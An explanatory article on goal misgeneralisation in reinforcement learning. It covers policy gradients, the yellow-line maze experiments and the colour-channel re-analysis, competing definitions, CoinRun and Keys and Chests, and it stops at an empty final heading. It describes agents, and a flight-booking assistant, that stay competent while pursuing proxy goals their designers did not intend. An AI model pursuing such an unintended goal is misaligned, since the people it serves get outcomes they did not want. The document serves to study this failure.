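# Goal misgeneralisation in deep learning: how models learn unintended patterns that still earn high training reward

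## How reward training selects behaviour

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine-learning systems, studied mostly in systems that learn from reward. The system learns a different pattern from the one its designers intended, but earns the same training score because both patterns lead to the same rewarded acts. The difference appears later, in a situation where the two patterns lead to different acts. The simple arithmetic of reward training explains much of why this happens.

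In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, for what it does. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward on average. "Reward" here means only this number and does not imply that the agent enjoys or seeks it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small example in which an agent, drawn as a mouse, moves around a maze containing one yellow diagonal line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment and describe its rules in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the line earns a reward of 10, the only reward available, and ends the attempt, or *episode*. If the agent never reaches the line, the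 episode ends after 500 steps. Each episode has a new maze, with different walls, a different size (from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells), a different background texture and the line in a different place, but the target is always a yellow line.

### From pixels to moves

At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the maze and outputs one move. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue), so the input is 12,288 numbers. The encoding of yellow turns out to matter. Yellow has no channel of its own, so a yellow pixel has high red and green values and a low blue value.

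The mapping from what an agent observes to what it does is its *policy*. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. A neural network is a long calculation, layer upon layer of multiplications and additions with a simple non-linear step in between, and its result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For the maze, the calculation ends in one score per move. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

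$$p_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

The agent then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Before training, the weights are also random, so the agent wanders. In the 5 × 5 maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek designed, an agent moving at random needed 96 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 4 for a trained agent.

Yellow colour, line shape, position and brightness in a single colour channel are all *features*, properties of the input that a network can respond to. A network's response to a feature is not programmed by hand but depends on the weights it learned in training.

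The *training distribution* is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. Here it consists of mazes with many layouts, all containing a yellow line. The *random seed* is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. For these agents, it sets the network's starting weights and which mazes they train on.

### The policy-gradient update

The simplest way to train such a network is to let the agent run through some mazes, see what reward each run earned, and nudge the weights so that the moves in well-rewarded runs become likelier. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's teaching material on reinforcement learning, derives the rule for the nudge, known as the policy gradient:

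$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\hat g,\qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\;R(\tau_i)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\theta$ is the full set of weights, and $k$ counts the updates.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, a small number that the engineers choose.
- $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th run through a maze (a *trajectory*): the list of situations and moves from start to finish. $N$ is the number of runs in the batch, and $t$ counts the steps within a run, up to the last step $T$.
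- $s_{i,t}$ is the situation at step $t$ of run $i$, here the picture of the maze, and $a_{i,t}$ is the move the agent made there.
- $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy, with its present weights, gives to move $a$ in situation $s$.
- $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that move likelier in that situation.
- $R(\tau_i)$ is the total reward of the run: 10 if the agent reached the line, 0 if it did not.

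As an example of the formula, suppose the agent is next to the line, with a 25% chance of each of its four moves. It happens to move left, onto the line, and receives a reward of 10. If we simplify by assuming that training adjusts the four scores directly, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-0.25=0.75$ for the score of "left" and $-0.25$ for each of the others. Multiplying by the reward of 10 and a step size of 0.1 raises the score of "left" by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. After the softmax, the agent has a 48% chance of moving left the next time it sees the same picture.

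The derivation also shows why the procedure needs no description of the maze. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities that the policy picks each move and that the maze responds to it in a certain way. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The weights do not affect how the maze works, so every term about the maze has a gradient of zero. Only the gradients of the policy's terms remain, and they are multiplied by the reward, which is not itself differentiated.

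Everything in the update therefore comes from the situations the agent visited, the moves it made there, and the rewards it received. If the agent never enters a maze with a red line, such mazes add no term to the sum. The sum also has no symbol for the designers' reason for giving the reward of 10. Suppose one laboratory wants an agent that fetches yellow objects and another wants one that fetches lines, and both train in mazes with a yellow line and give a reward of 10 for reaching it. If they use the same code and seed, and their computers carry out the same operations in the same order, their agents will have identical weights, so at most one laboratory will have the agent it wanted.

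Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of lecture slides, sums up the method as "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff", where "good" means only that the reward was high. In one example, a simulated humanoid is rewarded for its forward velocity. In one attempt it falls forwards, and in another it takes a small step forward and then falls backwards. The update pushes the policy towards falling forwards, although any onlooker would say the second attempt was closer to walking.

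Practical versions of the method often credit each move only with the reward that came after it. This makes no difference in the maze, where the only reward arrives at the end. Another common refinement subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the agent can expect from that situation, so moves in a run that earns less than the baseline become less likely. In the simplest form, a run that times out has $R=0$ and adds nothing to the update. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, a later relative of the policy gradient. All of these methods still compute updates only from the situations the agent visited and the rewards it received, so the designers' reason for giving the reward is still not an input.

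### How two features share the credit

A network's scores depend on features, and an update that makes a move likelier does so by strengthening the response to whatever features were present. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, describes reinforcement learning in these terms, as a process that selects patterns inside a model by the behaviour they cause. A toy agent makes this exact. Give it just two weights. The score for moving in some direction is

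$$x = w_c\,c + w_h\,h,$$

where $c$ is 1 if something yellow lies in that direction and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is 1 if a line lies there and 0 otherwise. In training the yellow thing is always the line, so $c$ and $h$ are equal in every direction of every maze. The gradient for $w_c$ then equals the gradient for $w_h$ at every step, and the two weights rise together. Training makes both large and the agent becomes very good at finding yellow lines.

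The gap between the weights, $w_c-w_h$, stays at the value set by the random seed at the start of training. If the finished agent reaches a fork with a yellow gem on the left and a red line on the right, the score for left is $w_c$ and the score for right is $w_h$, so the agent's preference depends only on the gap. Even ten million steps of training would not have changed that preference.

Unlike the toy example, real networks build their features during training, some features are easier to build than others, and the weights interact. A real agent's preference therefore need not be random, and the maze agents did show strong preferences. But the reward does no more to determine this preference in a real network than it does in the toy example.

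### Four rules with the same reward

The same point holds for whole rules of behaviour. The table lists four rules an agent might learn to follow and shows whether each would lead it to the training object and to two test objects, a yellow gem and a red line, which Langosco and colleagues put in the maze after training.

| Rule the agent follows | Yellow line (training) | Reward per training episode | Yellow gem (test) | Red line (test) |
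|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to yellow things | yes | 10 | yes | no |
| Go to lines | yes | 10 | no | yes |
| Go to yellow lines | yes | 10 | no | no |
| Go to whatever is bright in the red channel | yes | 10 | yes | yes |

The first four cells under "yellow line" are identical, and so are the rewards, but the last two columns contain every possible combination of yes and no. An engineer who watched only the training score could not tell which row described the agent, however long training ran.

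The fourth rule fits the training mazes, though no person would describe the task that way. Yellow is red plus green, so the yellow line, the yellow gem and the red line all have high values in the red channel. The network's input is three grids of numbers, one for each colour channel, and a high value in one grid is at least as direct a cue as "yellow", which requires comparing several. A rule about the green channel would fit the training mazes too, but it would lead the agent to the gem rather than the red line.

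If both test objects are in one maze, an agent with the first rule takes the gem and an agent with the second takes the line. The fourth rule gives no reason to prefer either. The third has no target, so we can't predict what an agent following it would do. Which of these counts as a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call a preference for the gem goal misgeneralisation if the agent's task was to collect lines. The intended pattern is the one the designers wanted, and any other pattern that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training is an unintended pattern, or *proxy*.

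Training does eliminate many rules. An agent that followed the rule "go to the upper right corner" would often run out of time in these mazes, because the line can appear anywhere. Reward separates two rules if and only if they lead to different acts in the mazes the agent visits. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a similar maze to reach a single object of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects. They write that behaviour with new pairs is "unconstrained by the training objective".

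In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training in such a maze gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. Their first theorem covers training in which a few mazes do distinguish the goals. If the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the mazes is distinguishing, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops short of the best possible score by some amount $\varepsilon$, so if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ the proxy policy can score well enough to count as fully trained. With a decoy gem in one maze out of a thousand, the agent that always goes for yellow loses at most a thousandth of the maximum reward on average.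 In the yellow-line mazes $\alpha$ is zero, so even perfect training would not determine which goal the agent learns.

The theorem shows that a proxy policy can survive training, but not how likely this is. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general situation as two settings of a network's weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

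A classifier trained on labelled examples is in the same position, because its training score depends only on whether its answers match the labels. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), every camel in the training photographs stands on sand and every horse on grass. A rule based on the background and a rule based on the animal therefore both match every label. The two rules give different answers only when the pairing changes, as in a photograph of a camel on grass.

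Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model trained with correct feedback stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that bumps into walls the first time it sees a red line has failed in a different way, because it has lost its skill.

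## The colour-versus-shape experiment

### The original test

The yellow-line maze is one of a set of experiments with arcade-style games in which Langosco and colleagues looked for agents that stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. In some of the other games, such as CoinRun, the agent learned to head for a place or in a direction instead of towards the object that earned the reward. The researchers wanted position to give no help in the maze, so they put the yellow diagonal line in a random place each time. That left two obvious visual cues, colour and shape, and each identified the target perfectly.

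The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. Its network had no memory, so each move depended only on the current picture. When the yellow gem and the red line were both placed at random, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 test cases.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first ran this test with different objects. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Except in occasional runs where it got stuck in a corner, the agent almost always went to the star. Together, the two tests rule out a simple attraction to gems, because the agents went to a gem when it was yellow and passed one by when it was red.

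The later version counts choosing the gem as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to seek lines. In the earlier version, Koch and colleagues similarly write that going to the star is undesirable "if it is a gem-collecting agent". Someone who wanted an agent that collects yellow objects would have been satisfied with either one.

Koch and colleagues attributed the agent's preference for colour over shape to inductive bias. Colour may be the easier feature, since an agent can read it off a single pixel but has to compare neighbouring pixels to recognise a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested whether this explained the preference and found that the answer depended on how the computer stores yellow.

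### Hidden lines and a smaller maze

They started from the original code and settings, and soon found that the agent often couldn't see the line or the gem. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze of 25 × 25 cells, each cell is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can vanish. In 100 randomly selected mazes, the line was invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

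This weakens the original result, since in many mazes the agent could not detect a red line to reject. As a rough estimate, if those rates held in the test mazes and the two objects vanished independently, both would be visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference, heading for whatever it could detect, would then reach the gem first about 65% of the time, rather than 50%. An agent that always chose the gem when it could detect it would do so about 85% of the time. The reported 89% is close to that 85%, and with 102 cases it is too high to be a chance result for an agent with no preference. The hidden lines therefore inflated the figure but probably did not create the preference.

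When the objects remained visible after the shrinking, they covered between one and four coloured pixels. A diagonal line and a gem drawn in two pixels may have the same shape, which would leave colour as the only cue. Less seriously, the yellows of the line and the gem did not quite match, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences by building a simpler version of the game. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, in which each of the three channels is either 0 or 255. Every maze was 5 × 5 cells, so both shapes were large enough to remain visible after the image was shrunk. They also changed the maze generator to avoid dead ends, where one object can block the only path to the other. In the test mazes, reaching either object ended the episode.

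The first agent they trained to find a yellow line in this version preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the original finding held after the fix. The change also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. This let them train enough agents to measure how much the result varies when only the random seed changes, which one or a few agents could not show. They trained six groups of agents, a little over 1,000 in all, and evaluated them in more than 10 million episodes.

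| Object in training | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured, as in the original game | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

### Measuring preference and capability

Goal misgeneralisation requires an agent that is still competent, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded two numbers for each agent in each test. They used the same 1,000 mazes throughout, none of which any agent had seen in training.

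The researchers measured capability by average episode length. A trained agent averages 4 steps and a random one 96, so an agent that averages 5 steps in a new test still navigates well, whichever object it reaches. The average can be misleading, because an agent that solves 60% of the mazes in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest until time runs out at 500 would average about 200 steps, which looks worse than random. The researchers found that this rarely happened.

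Preference is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. Even an agent that always pursues the same object scores below 100%, because in a small maze it sometimes walks over the other object on the way. The researchers measured how often this happens by putting an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference, 50% as none, and 20% as a full preference for the other object.

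A score well above 80% suggests that the agent steers around the other object, since it touches that object less often than it would by accident. The 20% figure applies to 5 × 5 mazes, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in the larger mazes of the original experiment.

### Why a green line changed the result

The first 100 agents were trained on the yellow line with the original textured backgrounds. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, most stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as capable but had no preference. So far, the results agree with the claim that these agents respond more to colour than to shape.

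Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same 100 agents a green line in place of the red one. Most stayed capable, but many now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had simply valued yellow above the line shape, the swap should have made no difference, because neither line is yellow. Most of these agents appeared to prefer colour when tested with the red line, but many appeared to prefer shape with the green line, even though the networks' weights were the same.

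The explanation starts from the way the game stores colour. A person looking at the maze has one impression, "yellow", and no conscious access to its components, whereas the agent receives yellow as high values in both the red grid and the green grid. Against a black background, which is 0 in all three grids, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
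| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

In training, the red and green grids contain identical pictures of the target, so an agent can find every yellow line using either grid alone.

In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that relies entirely on the green grid can detect only the gem, so it goes there. An onlooker concludes that it prefers colour to shape. An agent that relies entirely on the red grid can detect both objects, and the line's values in that grid exactly match those of the training target. If this agent has any preference, it should be for the line, and the onlooker would conclude that it prefers shape.

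If the red line is replaced with a green one, the two agents swap behaviour. The red-grid agent can no longer detect the line, so it goes to the gem. The green-grid agent now faces an exact copy of its training target, with a gem beside it. The onlooker would have to say that the red-grid agent has switched from colour to shape and the green-grid agent from shape to colour, although each is still following the rule it learned in training.

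Textured backgrounds complicate this, because a texture has its own values in all three colour channels. A yellow line on a bright texture can also show up in the blue channel, as a dark patch where the blue is missing, so an agent could learn to find it through any of the three. The game's textures also contain more of some colours than others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this made some channels more useful than others, and that this explained why the red-line and green-line tests did not give symmetrical results.

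To check, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for the red line and the green line then looked much more alike, as suspected. Grey backgrounds, on which a line shows up in all three channels, also removed the difference, but many more agents lost their competence there.

### Testing the channel explanation

A direct way to test whether the agents differ in which colour channel they use is to hold shape constant. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line, which both have the training shape but not the training colour. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

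The next step was to see whether this choice predicts the one in the original test. An agent that goes to the green line rather than the red one presumably relies on the green grid. By the reasoning above, the same agent should go to the yellow gem rather than the red line. The researchers fitted a straight line to the 100 agents, with the preference for green line over red line as the input $x$ and the preference for yellow gem over red line as the output $y$. The quality of such a fit is commonly given as

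$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the measured preference of agent $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the value the straight line predicts for it, and $\bar y$ is the average over all agents. A value of 1 means that the line predicts every agent perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average.

They found an $R^2$ of 0.56, so a test in which shape plays no part accounts for a little over half of the variation in a test meant to set colour against shape. This is the strongest evidence for the channel explanation, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter fit. But the red line appears in both tests, so anything that made an agent bad at reaching red lines would raise both of its scores, whether or not the agent relied on the green channel. There is some sign of such an effect, since the agents that preferred the red line to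 the green one were somewhat less capable, while those that preferred the green line were not. The researchers suggest that the colours of the maze walls or the mouse might be responsible.

Some agents do not fit the explanation. Agent-8894, named after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on the green grid would have chosen the gem over the red line. Agent-8894 may have learned the line shape as its main cue, with a weaker preference for green. Agents that chose the yellow gem over both the red and green lines are also hard to explain with a one-channel rule. Adding the red and green grids together would produce that behaviour, since a yellow object has twice the total brightness of a red or green one.

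The clearest failure came from the agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. A pure red line appears only in the red grid, so these agents had no choice of channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralisation. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the line and about half the gem, and the researchers write that they do not know how to explain this. Both objects are fully visible in the red grid, so an agent relying on that grid could pursue either. The yellow line has the right shape but an extra signal in the green grid that the training target never had, while the gem has the right colour in all three grids but the wrong shape. The agents therefore face a real choice between colour and shape, and what decides it seems to vary with the seed.

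When the same agents were offered a red line and a green or blue one, they reached the red line first in more than 80% of mazes, which is more often than accidental steps should allow. They appear to have steered around the other line, and the researchers suggest that they may have treated it as a wall. If so, agents don't always treat unfamiliar objects as neutral, and avoidance of one object can look like a preference for the other in a test that offers both.

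### Outliers among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their largest group, 512 agents, to reach a white line on a black background. White is 255 in all three colour channels, so these agents had even more ways to solve the same task. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and capability for each pair, which gave 22 numbers per agent. They then searched for unusual agents using clustering, outlier-detection software, and sorting.

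Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Most of the first 100 agents likewise preferred the right colour in the wrong shape to the right shape in the wrong colour. An agent could behave this way by relying on the blue grid, in which a yellow line does not appear. The preference was common among agents trained on yellow lines against textured backgrounds but almost absent among agents trained on white lines against black, so little of the original finding carries over to another training colour.

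Other agents were unusual in different ways.

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-9986 had no colour preference either, but it was much less capable when the objects were pure red, green or blue.
- Agent-2875 did worse than a randomly moving agent when both lines were of a single pure colour, and it strongly preferred purple lines.
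- Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when a maze contained two white lines, although each was exactly the object it had learned to reach.

A search through more than 11,000 numbers will always turn up some extreme values, and these could be noise. Each preference was measured over 1,000 mazes, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. A strong preference like Agent-439's is far outside that margin. Agent-6406, by contrast, seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but its scores were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers attributed this cycle to chance.

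The 512 agents differed only in their seed, which sets both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the experiment cannot show which of the two produced an outlier. Such an agent is also hard to anticipate. If one training run in 512 produces an agent like Agent-439, a laboratory that trained 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of not producing one. If a laboratory trains a single agent, its findings may not hold for agents trained with other seeds. Other kinds of model also behave differently in new situations when only the seed changes.

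An agent can learn more than a preference between two objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed some of the agents trained on a yellow line against a black background in mazes where both objects were invisible. The agents still reached one of the objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have had some way of searching a maze that did not depend on detecting a target, but the researchers did not identify it.

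### "Prefers colour" as a human description

Langosco and colleagues chose a yellow gem and a red line because a person would sort the two objects by colour and by shape. The test had only two possible results, so it would class an agent as preferring colour or shape even if the agent used neither. For example, an agent that relies on the green grid is recorded as preferring colour if the line in the test is red, but may be recorded as preferring shape if the line is green.

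The original observation was still correct. The original agent did go to the yellow gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralisation happens mostly through colour, since a colour channel is an aspect of colour. But the description "it goes to yellow things" is unreliable for predicting new cases. It implies that the agent will choose a yellow gem over a green line, which was false for many of the 100 agents. "It goes to things that are bright in the green channel" predicts more of the results, although hardly anyone would have thought of it by looking at the maze.

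Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the channel explanation from the agents' choices and did not examine the networks' internal calculations. They attribute only part of the behaviour to the way the computer encodes colour. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied another simple environment and found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was "often inexplicable". Many of the maze agents had middling preferences and made mixed use of channels, so that account fits them better than any single rule does.

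The maze is also very small, with 25 cells and a handful of objects. The objects have pure colours, which are rare in photographs, where almost everything has some red, green and blue in it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that such an environment may be too uniform for an agent to learn any meaningful generalisation, and they expect more complex agents that work from images to have real preferences between colour and shape. The direction of that preference can vary. Shape tended to outweigh colour in Brown and Young's maze agents, which had a different network and encountered objects whose colours mostly used a single channel.

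## What counts as goal misgeneralisation

A maze agent that walks past a red line to reach a yellow gem can still navigate mazes. To call its behaviour goal misgeneralisation, an observer must also judge that the agent is pursuing a goal and that its designers intended a different one. Researchers have two standard definitions, which sometimes classify the same behaviour differently.

### Agents and devices

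Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for an agent that is trained on a reward function $R$ and then placed in an environment that differs from training. It occurs if the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward function, $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective.

"Appears to optimise" needs a test, because an imaginative observer can find a purpose in almost any movement. The researchers took theirs from Orseau, McGill and Legg, who in 2018 proposed comparing two kinds of explanation. Perhaps the thing that moved is an *agent*, which has an objective and mostly takes steps that serve it. Or perhaps it is a *device*, a fixed table that gives an action for each observation and contains no objective. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, the two explanations give these probabilities:

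$$A(\tau)=\sum_R w_R\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d w_d\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the probability of the path if an agent produced it, and $D(\tau)$ is its probability if a device did. $P(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with objective $R$ would take this path, and $w_R$ is the weight the observer gave that objective beforehand. The sum for $D(\tau)$ weights the probability of the path under each device $d$ in the same way. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the paths it takes there, $A(\tau)>D(\tau)$. The observer can then estimate which objective the agent has, since each objective's weight after the observer sees the path is proportional to $w_R\,P(\tau\mid R)$.

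Each probability is a weighted sum over many candidates, so it isn't enough for some objective to fit the path. If an observer allows a million equally likely objectives, each gets a millionth of the weight, and the best one has to fit well enough to make up for that.

Langosco and colleagues tried the formula on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible objectives were all of the form "reach this square". An agent could see its own position and usually stepped towards its square, with some random steps mixed in. A device could see only what lay directly ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The researchers compared four kinds of path:

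| Path | $-\log A(\tau)$ | $-\log D(\tau)$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation: the goal has moved, but the path leads to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: the start has moved, and the path wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

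A lower number means a better explanation. The path to the goal's old location is millions of times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation, while the wandering path is about 14 times more likely under the device explanation. The robust and misgeneralising paths both count as agent behaviour, so only the reward distinguishes them.

The researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from a trained network. The misgeneralising path is the shortest route to the old square, and the wandering path takes random steps until it happens to cross a memorised route. The check therefore shows that the formula sorts cases whose answers were known in advance. The sums soon become intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to choose. They computed the two probabilities only for the grid,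 so in the arcade games they judged the agent goal-directed by watching it play.

The other half of the definition, low reward, is even looser. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that Langosco and colleagues formalise goal-directedness but never define what counts as low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the loss against the best possible policy. They call a level $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns over $C$ less true reward there than the best possible policy. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and such levels were rare enough in training, a policy can count as fully trained and still lose more than $\beta C$. With $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, that is over 45% of the maximum reward.

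Marklund and colleagues object that measuring an agent's shortfall from the best policy doesn't separate a disappointing agent from a harmful one. They compare performance with a *baseline value*, the value the designers would get if they deployed no agent at all. An agent that earns nothing in a game is no worse than having no agent, but some misgeneralising agents fall below the baseline.

### Still able to do the intended task

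Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that did not depend on reinforcement learning. It rests on two terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model for that task from scratch. Tuning might mean a different prompt or a little extra training.
- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, with no tuning.

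Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The other goal has to be a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal or have anything like a desire.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the terms with an assistant simple enough that each term has an exact meaning. It books flights for a user, Alice, by scoring each flight on its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are $-1$, $-5$ and $-3$, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The assistant learns from two past bookings, and in both Alice chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her true weights explain both choices, but so do the weights $1$, $-5$ and $2$, which the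 assistant happens to learn. Suppose it then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight with a price of 3 and a night flight with a price of 9. Alice would score them $-3$ and $-12$, but the assistant scores them 3 and 11 and books the expensive night flight.

In this example, quick tuning means resetting three weights. The assistant is capable of choosing as Alice would, because an engineer could type in her weights. Its behaviour is consistent with a preference for expensive night flights, so this is goal misgeneralisation, even though the example involves no neural network or reward. For a large network, "quickly" has no such exact meaning, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

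Only Shah and colleagues' definition requires the model to be capable of the intended goal. In a platform game, for example, the prize might always lie at the right-hand end during training. The designers then move it to a high ledge that the agent could reach only with a kind of jump it never had to learn. The agent runs skilfully past the ledge to the right-hand end. By Langosco and colleagues' definition this is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is goal-directed and earns little reward. By Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure if teaching the agent the jump would take about as long as training a new agent.

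The agent ran past the ledge. If it had been pursuing prizes, it would have gone there and failed, so it has a wrong goal as well as a missing skill. Shah and colleagues' definition takes only the missing skill into account. Their condition is still sensible for anyone who wants to repair the agent, because correcting its goal alone would not get it the prize.

Something similar could be true of real agents. If a maze agent trained to fetch yellow lines relies entirely on the green colour channel, it cannot detect a red line. Whether it counts as capable of fetching red lines depends on how much retraining it would need.

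### CoinRun and the wall

CoinRun is the best-known example. The agent starts at the left of a side-scrolling level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

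They counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end. Since an agent running right will touch some coins by accident, they also measured how often it touched an invisible coin. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, ten random seeds and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

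CoinRun fits both definitions. The agent plays well but earns little reward. Reaching a coin in the middle of a level takes the same jumping and dodging that the agent already does on its way to the end, so a little tuning would very probably be enough to teach it to collect the coin.

It is harder to say which goal the agent had instead. "Move right" fits its behaviour, but so does "go to the tall wall at the end", and in the training levels both lead to the same moves. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two goals by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

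Besides the policy, the network has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come for use in training. Both outputs share the same image-processing layers. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

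With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through it. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, which Langosco and colleagues call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Their definition can still be applied here, because it depends only on the paths the policy takes. But "the network's goal" is ambiguous when two parts of one network follow different patterns. Because the two parts can differ, engineers could not conclude that a policy would fetch coins just because its critic valued them correctly.

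### Keys that open nothing

In the game Keys and Chests, the agent walks around a maze picking up keys. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

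In CoinRun the agent learned to move in a particular direction, while here it learned to collect keys, which are a means to the intended end of opening chests. Its persistence makes it easy to describe as goal-directed, but it is less clear whether its reward counts as low. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still earns the full reward, only later. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the reward that follows it by about 10%. The serious losses come from episodes in which the agent never opens the remaining chests. The average test reward was much lower than the training reward, though that comparison is fair only if both kinds of maze offer the same maximum reward.

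### Following an anti-expert

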